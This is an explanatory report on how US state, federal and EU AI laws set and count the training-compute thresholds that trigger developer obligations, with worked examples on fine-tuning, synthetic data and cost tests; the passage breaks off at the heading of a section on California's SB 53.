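# How AI laws define the training compute that triggers obligations

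## What training compute is and why laws use it as a trigger

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence model. Since 2023, several governments have used this number to trigger legal obligations. Once a model's training passes a set total, called the compute threshold, its developer has to report to a regulator, publish safety plans or assess the model for serious risks. For example, from 1 January 2027, a company whose model took more than 10^26 operations to train will have to report critical safety incidents to New York State within 72 hours. A company with no model above that threshold will not have this duty under that law, however capable its models are.

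The threshold is 10^26 operations in the main American texts and 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act. Comparing the two figures directly can mislead, because the laws also differ in which operations they count. The same model has a higher total if its developer counts later training, or the computation used to generate training data, in addition to the largest training run.

### Operations, totals and speeds

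An operation is one step of arithmetic on two numbers, usually an addition or a multiplication. A model's parameters are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts them repeatedly, and nearly all of that work is multiplication and addition. Most of it uses floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation, which stores a number as digits and an exponent. One operation on such numbers is a FLOP. Chips can also work with integers, or whole numbers, and the state laws cover "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot avoid the count by switching number formats.

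FLOP is a total, like kilometres travelled, while FLOP per second is a speed. The two are easy to confuse because people use the abbreviation FLOPS for both. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), for example, gives California's threshold, which is a total, in "FLOPS". US Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, set a threshold for models as a total and one for computing clusters that included a speed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the cluster threshold as 10^20 operations per second combined with networking above 100 gigabits per second. A cluster of exactly that speed would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations at full speed. Training runs use only part of their chips' theoretical speed, and at 40 percent the same job would take 29 days.

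### The stages of building a model

Pre-training is the large first run that gives a model its general abilities. For a language model, the developer collects text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. This process repeats across trillions of tokens.

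Post-training follows pre-training. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as well-written answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or writing code, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the arithmetic in reinforcement learning goes into producing the attempts, before the algorithm updates the model's parameters. Whether those operations count as "training" depends on the definition.

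Training often also involves a second model. An existing model may write some of the training text, which is then called synthetic data. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually larger. Training the student may take a small fraction of the operations used to train the teacher, although the student's abilities depend on both. Single-run counting includes only the operations of one training run, so it gives the student a low figure. Cumulative counting adds up several stages of a model's development, so the total depends on which stages the law includes.

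### Estimating the total

For language models, engineers estimate the compute of a training run with a short formula:

C = 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the model forwards to get a prediction takes 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards from the error takes about twice as many, or 4, because the algorithm has to calculate how the error depends on each parameter and on the signals passing between the model's layers.

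Take a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Pre-training alone puts this model well over the EU threshold of 10^25 and at about a third of the American threshold of 10^26. To reach 10^26 with the same number of parameters, the developer would need to train on about 42 trillion tokens.

The formula is approximate. It leaves out some smaller computations, and for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, P has to be the number in use. It also overstates the compute used in stages where a model runs without learning. Generating a token takes only the forward pass, so the factor drops from 6 to roughly 2. If the hypothetical model wrote a trillion tokens of synthetic data, it would use 8 × 10^23 FLOP, around 2 percent of its pre-training compute. If the developer kept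 only one of every hundred candidates the model wrote, producing a trillion tokens of kept text would take 8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the compute of the pre-training run.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can estimate training compute in advance because it chooses the model's size and the amount of data, and has to secure the chips, before training starts. This lets a law attach duties before the finished model exists, whereas capabilities can't be tested until there is a model to test.

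The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the fullest official reasoning for using training compute as a trigger. The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies needed a simple way to tell whether they had one. Training compute combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples into one figure that a provider can estimate fairly easily, so one threshold can replace two. The Commission considered a precise list of capabilities unworkable because models and their uses vary so much. It settled on 10^23 FLOP as an indicator for models that generate language or turn text into images or video. It describes this as roughly the compute developers use to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data,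 which would be about 17 trillion tokens by the formula above.

Training compute also roughly tracks how much a developer spends. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second that achieves 40 percent of it would need about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour, that would cost nearly 140 million dollars. Few small companies can spend that much on one model, so a high threshold leaves most of them out without a separate test of company size. The cost of a given amount of compute falls as chips get faster and cheaper, and some drafters added a cost threshold as well. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes the bill that New York's legislature first passed, which required a compute cost above 100 million dollars in addition to the 10^26 operations.

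Training compute is only a rough measure of capability. More compute has generally produced more capable models, but the European Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and uses it as the most suitable approach at present. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech meets the Commission's 10^23 criterion but doesn't count as a general-purpose AI model, because it performs a narrow set of tasks. A threshold can also miss risky models. Singer and Phillips-Robins warn that more efficient algorithms may allow developers to train such a model with less compute than California's threshold.

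Another argument for using compute is that training on this scale requires physical resources, including many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Ansari, using terms common in the field, describes compute as detectable, excludable (governments can restrict access to advanced chips) and quantifiable. Data and algorithms are harder to control in these ways. So far, though, this is an argument about what regulators could do more than what they do. Ansari finds that existing rules rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

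### What a definition has to settle

A company can apply a threshold such as "more than 10^26 operations" only if the law also specifies which operations count, whose operations are added together, when a duty begins, and who bears it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the amended text of the state's law on advanced AI models, sets out the threshold and these four elements in three short subdivisions.

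New York's law defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data and general output, adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A model at or below that figure is outside the definition. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to be a model with systemic risk, the Act's stricter class for the most advanced models. The provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate other models on other criteria.

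New York counts compute cumulatively, including the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies. The text does not mention synthetic data or the training of a teacher model. The earlier version of the law separately covered models that developers derived from a frontier model through distillation, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and the amendment removed that provision together with the cost test.

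It is less clear whose operations should be counted together. A frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" the necessary computing power, which suggests counting that person's own operations. "Person" includes a group "acting in concert", so two companies that split a training run between them might count as one. Affiliated companies matter in these definitions only for the revenue test. The wording is least clear when one company, called a downstream modifier, fine-tunes another's model. The phrase "original training run" leaves it unclear whether the original developer's operations count toward the modifier's total.

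When a developer becomes covered depends on the law's wording. The New York definition covers a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and it includes intended compute. A company can therefore become a frontier developer on the first day of a run that it plans to take past 10^26 operations. Some duties may fall due later, such as the law's transparency report, which is due by the time the company deploys the model. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission when it is developing a model with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

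New York imposes duties in two tiers. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about new models. A large frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and register with the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

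### Which instruments have legal force

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill on AI development, in September 2024. A year later he signed its lighter successor, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the state opened its registration portal on 10 November, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has a comparable law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

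The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission will base its enforcement on its guidelines, although they do not bind those providers and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A federal statute could override the American state laws, but Congress has not passed one as of early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) identifies three main attempts at an override over the past year: a December 2025 executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, a March 2026 White House legislative framework, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. An executive order can direct federal lawyers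 to challenge a state's law in court, but it does not by itself repeal that law.

The main bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced on 23 July 2026. It covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the original wording would stop states from creating substantive new duties for AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is now reworking the bill to displace only less strict state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If the bill does not pass before a new Congress convenes in January, it has to start again. Passage soon looks doubtful, since a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate speaking on 1 December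 did not expect a comprehensive federal law within a year, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

| Instrument | Date | Compute threshold | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Issued October 2023 | 10^26 operations | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | In force August 2024 | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption of systemic risk | In force; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 |
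| California SB 1047 | Passed the legislature August 2024 | 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
| European Commission guidelines | Published July 2025 | 10^23 FLOP, as an indicator of a general-purpose model | Not binding |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | 10^26 operations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
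| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced July 2026 | 10^26 operations | Pending bill |

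## US Executive Order 14110: reporting above 10^26 operations

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, certain powerful AI models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President collect information from industry to support national defence.

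Section 4.2 required companies to report on their models, but not to get permission to train them. Companies had to describe their training activities, who owned and possessed the model's weights (the parameters that training sets), and how they protected the training and the weights from attackers. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, a structured search for a system's flaws and dangerous abilities.

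### The definition and the interim conditions

The order targets what it calls "dual-use foundation models". These models are trained on broad data, generally use self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), contain at least tens of billions of parameters and work across a wide range of contexts. They also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards meant to stop users from using these abilities.

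This definition contains no number of operations and depends partly on abilities that a company can't test before training. Section 4.2(b) told the Secretary of Commerce to define measurable technical conditions and update them regularly. Until then, the reporting duties applied to:

- any model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
- any model trained primarily on biological sequence data using more than 10^23 such operations;
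- any computing cluster in a single data centre with networking above 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

It is unclear how the definition of a dual-use foundation model and these conditions fit together. Read literally, "any model" above 10^26 operations was reportable, even one that did a single narrow task. But the reporting duty fell on companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models", which suggests that a model also had to at least plausibly meet the definition.

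The main threshold was high for its time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold.

The threshold for models trained on biological sequences, such as strings of DNA letters or amino acids, was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. Such a model might help someone design a pathogen even if it were much smaller than a general chatbot. By the formula C = 6PD, a model with 20 billion parameters would reach 10^23 operations after training on about 830 billion tokens.

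The order does not define "primarily", which matters when a developer adapts a general model to biology. Suppose the developer spends 5 × 10^25 operations training on ordinary text and then 2 × 10^23 on protein sequences. If both runs count, biological data accounts for about 0.4 percent of the compute, so the 10^26 threshold applies and the model is below it. If only the second run counts, all the training data is biological and the model is over the 10^23 threshold.

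The cluster condition applied to hardware even if no one had used it to train a large model. About 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second would meet it. Section 4.2(c) of the order combined the hardware and model conditions. It directed the Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. In the meantime, a model counted for this purpose only if it required more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster that met the hardware condition. A foreign customer who split a run between two smaller data centres could therefore fall outside section 4.2(c), even if the model had passed 10^26 operations.

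The order also defines an operation more broadly than engineers usually do, as "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers or integers. An assignment stores a value in memory. The 6PD formula leaves assignments out, so a literal count would be higher than the usual estimate. The order gives no method for making that count.

### What "trained using" leaves open

The main condition covers a model that "was trained using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold. The order defines dozens of terms but not "training", so the phrase allows several different compute totals for the same model.

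It is unclear whether later fine-tuning counts toward the threshold. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Counted together, the two stages total 1.1 × 10^26 and the developer has to report, but neither stage reaches the threshold on its own. The cumulative reading seems more natural, because reinforcement learning is also training and the condition describes the model rather than a run. However, it has the awkward consequence that a model could cross the threshold through routine updates long after its release.

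Synthetic data can change the result by more. The hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model in the previous section took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to pre-train. Suppose its developer uses it to write training text for a second model of the same size, and this takes 8 × 10^25 operations because the developer keeps only one in every hundred candidate texts. If pre-training the second model also takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the two steps total 1.16 × 10^26, or 1.52 × 10^26 with the first model's pre-training included. On a broad reading, the developer used all this computing power to train the second model, but on a narrow reading, training means only the process that adjusts the second model's parameters, and the total stays at 3.6 × 10^25. Distillation raises the same question about the operations used to train the teacher model.

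The phrase "was trained" also does not specify who did the training. Suppose one company publishes a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, and a second company fine-tunes it with 10^22. The second company is arguably developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it might have to report to the government even though it did very little of the training. Counting only each company's own operations would avoid this, but a company could then add 9 × 10^25 operations to another developer's large model without having to report.

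These gaps mattered less in a temporary condition than they would in a permanent statute, because the Secretary of Commerce could close them when defining the technical conditions. The Commerce Department's proposed rule of September 2024 addressed some of them.

### The proposed reporting rule of September 2024

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first collected the information through a mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. On 11 September it proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have required quarterly notices. After a notice, BIS would send the company detailed questions to answer within 30 days. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and noted that the operations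 threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use".

The proposed trigger was "any AI model training run using more than 10^26 computational operations". The proposed rule defined training, or a training run, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. The definition included pre-training techniques and fine-tuning techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its further training. It therefore made clear that fine-tuning counted as training, which the order had left unsettled.

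The rule did not tell companies to add runs together, so the natural reading is that each run counted separately. On that reading, a developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would have had nothing to report. There is some room to argue otherwise, because the rule used "training" and "training run" as synonyms, and a regulator could have treated a planned sequence of stages as one process. The proposed text did not explain where one run ended and the next began, an obvious gap for a company near the threshold to exploit.

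Counting by run gives a clear answer for companies that build on each other's models. A company that fine-tuned another company's published model would have had to report only if its own run passed 10^26 operations, so a run of 10^22 operations would not have required a report, however large the original training was. The compute used to generate synthetic data probably did not count when a separate model produced the data in advance, because that model was not learning. There is a stronger case for counting the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, because they are part of how it learns.

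Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition together, as in D = A × B + C. BIS specified that companies should count this as two operations, as the 6PD formula does. Counting it as one could have halved a company's reported total, putting a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations at 7.5 × 10^25, below the threshold.

For clusters, the proposal raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the order's requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. It also specified computing speed "without sparsity", meaning that companies would leave out the increase in advertised speed that some chips get from skipping zeros in a calculation. BIS planned to use a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which had a threshold of 10^23 operations.

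### The export rule on model weights

Four months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which counted training compute differently. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, although companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. It tightened controls on advanced chips and, for the first time, required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced AI models. BIS was particularly concerned about theft, because anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them and send them anywhere instantly.

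According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the export control covered closed-weight models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count was cumulative, including operations from both pre-training and subsequent training, according to the National Law Review. A model with 9 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would therefore have needed an export licence, but its developer would not have had to report it under the most natural reading of the proposed reporting rule.

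Each rule's method suits its purpose. The reporting rule is built around runs, so the government learns about large computing jobs as companies plan and carry them out. The export control applies to the finished weights, and anyone who steals them benefits from every stage of their training.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, did not need a licence. A company could therefore improve a published model substantially in private and claim that the result was exempt because of its origin. To limit this, BIS controlled closed models derived from open ones if, as Perkins Coie summarises it, the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the total.

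If a company adds 10^25 operations of training to a published model trained with 2 × 10^26 and keeps the new weights private, its version remains exempt, although the combined total is more than twice the 10^26 threshold. If the company adds 3 × 10^25, its version needs a licence. The test depends on the company's own contribution, so the control applies to major private improvements to a large public model but not to minor fine-tuning.

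The rule used a similar percentage for approved data-centre operators abroad. They needed authorisation from BIS to train a controlled model outside a list of 19 favoured countries, which included the United States. Outside those countries, they could still fine-tune a controlled model if the fine-tuning used no more than 25 percent of the original model's training operations, according to the copy of the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). This limit grew with the original model, unlike the fixed figure of 2.5 × 10^25, so a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could be fine-tuned with up to 5 × 10^25. The rule's paragraph on this does not specify whether several rounds of fine-tuning share one limit. Two rounds at 20 percent each would exceed the limit only if they were added together.

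Under a note elsewhere in the rule, controlled weights produced abroad included fine-tuned or quantized weights (stored with less numerical precision to make the model smaller), so these changes could not take a model out of the control.

BIS then announced that its officers would not enforce the requirements due to take effect on 15 May 2025, and that it would formally rescind the rule and issue a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. AGORA lists the rule as defunct.

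### The revocation and what later laws kept

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, before the export rule's compliance date. A new order in the Federal Register (2025) directed senior White House advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under the old one. The proposed reporting rule cited Executive Order 14110 as part of its legal authority. The export rule was based on separate export-control law, so the revocation did not end it and BIS had to withdraw it.

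The 10^26 figure outlasted the order and reappears in SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the pending FRONTIER Act. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also kept the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations". The proposed reporting rule used the broader term "computational operations" and gave integer and floating-point operations as examples.

By September 2024, Belfield was describing 10^26 operations as a standard for additional scrutiny, although he included the EU's AI Act in this trend and its threshold is ten times lower. He expected the figure to rise over time so that it would cover only a few systems. The order allowed for this by requiring the Secretary of Commerce to update the conditions. A number in a statute is harder to change unless the legislature lets an agency change it. If the threshold stays fixed, it may cover many more models. Belfield considers a training run of 2 ×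 10^29 FLOP, 2,000 times the threshold, possible by 2030.

New York's definition of a frontier model omits other parts of the order. It does not require tens of billions of parameters or an ability to perform dangerous tasks, and it has no lower threshold for biological data. A model trained on DNA sequences with 10^24 operations met the order's interim condition but falls well outside New York's definition. Unlike the order, New York's definition expressly counts training after the original run.

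Federal executive policy has since moved towards testing what models can do. Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, calls for a classified benchmarking process to decide whether an AI system's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

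## California's vetoed SB 1047: compute, cost and a separate rule for fine-tuning

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety protocols, assess their models for catastrophic risks and hire outside auditors. Its definition of those models went beyond the executive order's by combining the number of operations with a cost in dollars and by setting a separate threshold for fine-tuning.

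### Two routes to a covered model

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), calls the models it regulates "covered models". Before 2027, a developer could create one in either of two ways:

- training a model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, at a computing cost above $100 million;
- fine-tuning an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a computing cost above $10 million.

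The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected in a letter of 2 August 2024 that the bill applied to fine-tuning regardless of cost, which was true at the time. Amendments later that month added the $10 million cost condition. Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explains that a person had duties only if they did the full threshold amount of fine-tuning themselves. Someone who downloads an open model often can't tell how much fine-tuning it has already had.

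The second route, for fine-tuning, applied only if the original model was already covered. Suppose a company takes a published model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 5 × 10^25 of its own. The original is below the 10^26 threshold, so the second route doesn't apply. The combined total of 1.4 × 10^26 is above the threshold, but it is unclear whether the first route would count both companies' operations together.

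The bill is also unclear about whether a model is covered if a single developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. It defines fine-tuning as further training of a model that is already covered, so reinforcement learning on a model below the threshold seems to be ordinary training that counts toward the 10^26. But the bill also defines a developer as the person who performs the "initial training" and prices the compute at the start of training, which fits a single run better than a series of stages. The definition of a covered model does not mention synthetic data or distillation.

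### How the cost test worked

The developer had to make a reasonable estimate of the cost, based on average cloud computing prices when training began, even if prices fell during the run. A company that owned its chips or had negotiated a large discount would use the same prices as one that rented chips at the full rate. Salaries and payments for data did not count.

At exactly 10^26 operations, the price at which training costs $100 million is:

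$100,000,000 ÷ 10^26 = $10^-18 per operation, or $1 for every 10^18 operations

This price corresponds to a rent of $1.44 an hour for the example chip in the first section, which needs about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At the $2 an hour assumed in that section, any run above the compute threshold would also meet the cost test. At $1 an hour, 10^26 operations would cost about $69 million, so a model just above the compute threshold would not be covered.

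Prices in 2024 were close to this boundary. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the blogger thezvi, cites rough estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of $70 million for 10^26 operations, or $110 million on rented A100s, an older type of chip. The bill did not specify whether the average price should cover all chips or only the type the developer used. For a model trained with just over 10^26 operations, that choice could have decided whether the law applied.

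### Why the bill had a cost test, and what falling prices would have done

When Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, its definition of covered models did not yet include cost, but his office made the case for the bill by describing systems above 10^26 operations as costing more than $100 million to train. The definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and, as thezvi summarises it, models expected to match what that much compute would have achieved in 2024. A developer with more efficient algorithms could therefore have had duties well below 10^26 operations.

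Wiener then replaced this performance test with the cost test to avoid covering startups by accident, as he explains in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). Andreessen Horowitz replied that even early-stage AI startups routinely had training costs above $100 million, and that several in its portfolio had raised well over that amount to pay for training. But money raised is weak evidence, because the bill counted only the computing cost of one model, and a startup may spread its funding over several models, salaries and data.

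Under the performance test, better algorithms would have brought in models trained with less and less compute. The change to a cost test would instead have let developers use more compute each year before reaching $100 million. The table shows the compute needed to satisfy both conditions at different prices, ignoring inflation.

| Price per 10^18 operations | Cost of 10^26 operations | Compute needed for a new model | Compute needed for fine-tuning |
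|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $200 million | 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |
| $1.00 | $100 million | 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |
| $0.50 | $50 million | 2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |
| $0.25 | $25 million | 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 |

The cost condition on fine-tuning would have started to matter later, once the price of 10^18 operations fell below about 33 cents. At one dollar, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, three times the $10 million threshold. From 2026, both dollar amounts would also have followed California's consumer price index. Rising consumer prices and cheaper computing would each have increased the compute needed to reach those amounts.

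thezvi concluded that the 10^26 figure was effectively dead and the $100 million figure had replaced it. He still expected little practical effect at first, since the leading developers would soon be spending far more than $100 million on a model. The cost test would have mattered more for companies behind them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects, in its median forecast, that 81 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. A fixed compute threshold would cover all of them, whereas SB 1047 would have left out those that cost less than $100 million.

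### Derivatives and who was responsible for them

A company that fine-tuned a covered model past both limits would have become the developer of a new covered model, with its own duties. Otherwise, it would have had no duties as a developer, and the company that trained the original model would have remained responsible.

The bill did this through a category called "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies combined with other software, copies changed in ways other than fine-tuning, and some fine-tuned copies. Before releasing a covered model, its developer had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer could not release the model if a derivative posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harm. Its duties to report incidents and to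 be able to shut models down covered only the derivatives it controlled, so it did not have to switch off a copy someone else had downloaded.

The wording for fine-tuned copies appears to contain a drafting error. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Fine-tuning with 10^22 operations costs about $10,000 at a dollar per 10^18, so the clause, read literally, excludes the cheap fine-tuning that most people do. The June version had no cost condition for fine-tuned copies and included all of them up to the compute limit. A court might have corrected this by relying on the bill's instruction to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes, or by treating the fine-tuned copy as a covered model in its own right, because more than 10^26 operations had gone into training it.

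The bill had a similar gap when several companies modified a model in turn. If one company fine-tunes a covered model with 2 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25 more, neither reaches the threshold alone, but the final model has had 4 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning, arguably too much to still count as a derivative of the original. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to stop companies from coordinating their runs to evade the rule, and the bill's definition of "person" included groups acting in concert. It is not clear that either would apply to two companies that had no agreement with each other.

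In its June 2024 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) doubted whether an original developer could guarantee a model's safety through so much later training. It compared leaked specifications, which suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, with OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 operations to train, fine-tuning on 200,000 tokens would take about 3 × 10^17, a hundred-millionth of the bill's fine-tuning threshold. A change in behaviour does not necessarily make a model dangerous, but the gap is large enough to support the committee's doubt.

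The committee described the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations as nearly a third of the original compute, which is true only for a model trained with close to 10^26 operations. For a model trained with 4 × 10^26, it is 7.5 percent. Under an earlier version of the bill, a fine-tuned model stopped being a derivative once the new training exceeded 25 percent of the original compute. The EU guidelines also use a fraction, one third. A threshold set as a fraction rises with the original model's compute, but the company doing the fine-tuning has to know what that compute was. The earlier version of the bill therefore required developers to supply that figure when they gave others access that allowed fine-tuning.

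### The power to revise the thresholds

The bill would have required California's Government Operations Agency to update both compute thresholds by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The agency would have had to consider the compute used to train models already identified as likely to cause critical harm, similar federal thresholds, and the views of academics, industry and open-source developers. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the regulations. If the agency had adopted none, the original thresholds would have stayed in force.

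The committee gave reasons for lowering or raising the threshold. Better data and model designs might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous. Models trained with 10^26 might also turn out to be harmless, and overseeing them would waste regulators' time. Andreessen Horowitz objected that the regulator's power to change the threshold had no guardrails and could extend the bill to more startups. The committee considered the regulator's discretion tightly constrained, and the bill's text supports that view, at least for startups with small training budgets.

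The agency could not change the dollar amounts, so it had much less power to lower the main threshold than to raise it. At a dollar per 10^18 operations, training a model with 10^25 operations costs $10 million. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would not have covered that model, because it would still not meet the $100 million cost condition. The committee recognised that the legislature might have to change the cost condition if cheaper models proved dangerous.

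### The veto and the argument about scale

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, questioned whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and number of computations or on its actual risks. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large system performed them.

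In the press release *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. But the two objections are compatible, because a threshold can miss dangerous small models and include harmless large ones.

Wiener gave a better answer in his July letter, which presented 10^26 operations as a way to exclude models that, on the evidence at the time, could not cause critical harm. Developers had already tested the publicly released models for highly hazardous capabilities, and none of them had used that much compute. The bill used scale to decide which developers had to assess their models, but its ban on release depended on the risk of harm. It therefore did take actual risks into account, but only for models above the thresholds.

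*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) also defends cost and compute thresholds. It accepts that they can be poor measures of risk, but argues that they may be the only workable ones until governments can evaluate AI systems well themselves. This argument is strongest for light duties such as registration, which are a small burden on the developer of a harmless model, and weaker for SB 1047, which also required annual audits and could block a release. An earlier version of the bill let developers avoid most duties by certifying that a model was safe, but the Assembly committee removed this exemption, partly because developers had to make the judgement before the model existed. As a result, the developer of a large but harmless model could not avoid the assessments and audits under the final bill.

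Newsom's point about small, specialised models is harder to answer, because SB 1047 had no equivalent of the executive order's lower threshold for biological models. That threshold was 10^23 operations. At a dollar per 10^18 operations, a model at the threshold would cost about $100,000 to train, a thousandth of the bill's $100 million minimum.

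## California's SB 53: original training plus later modifications

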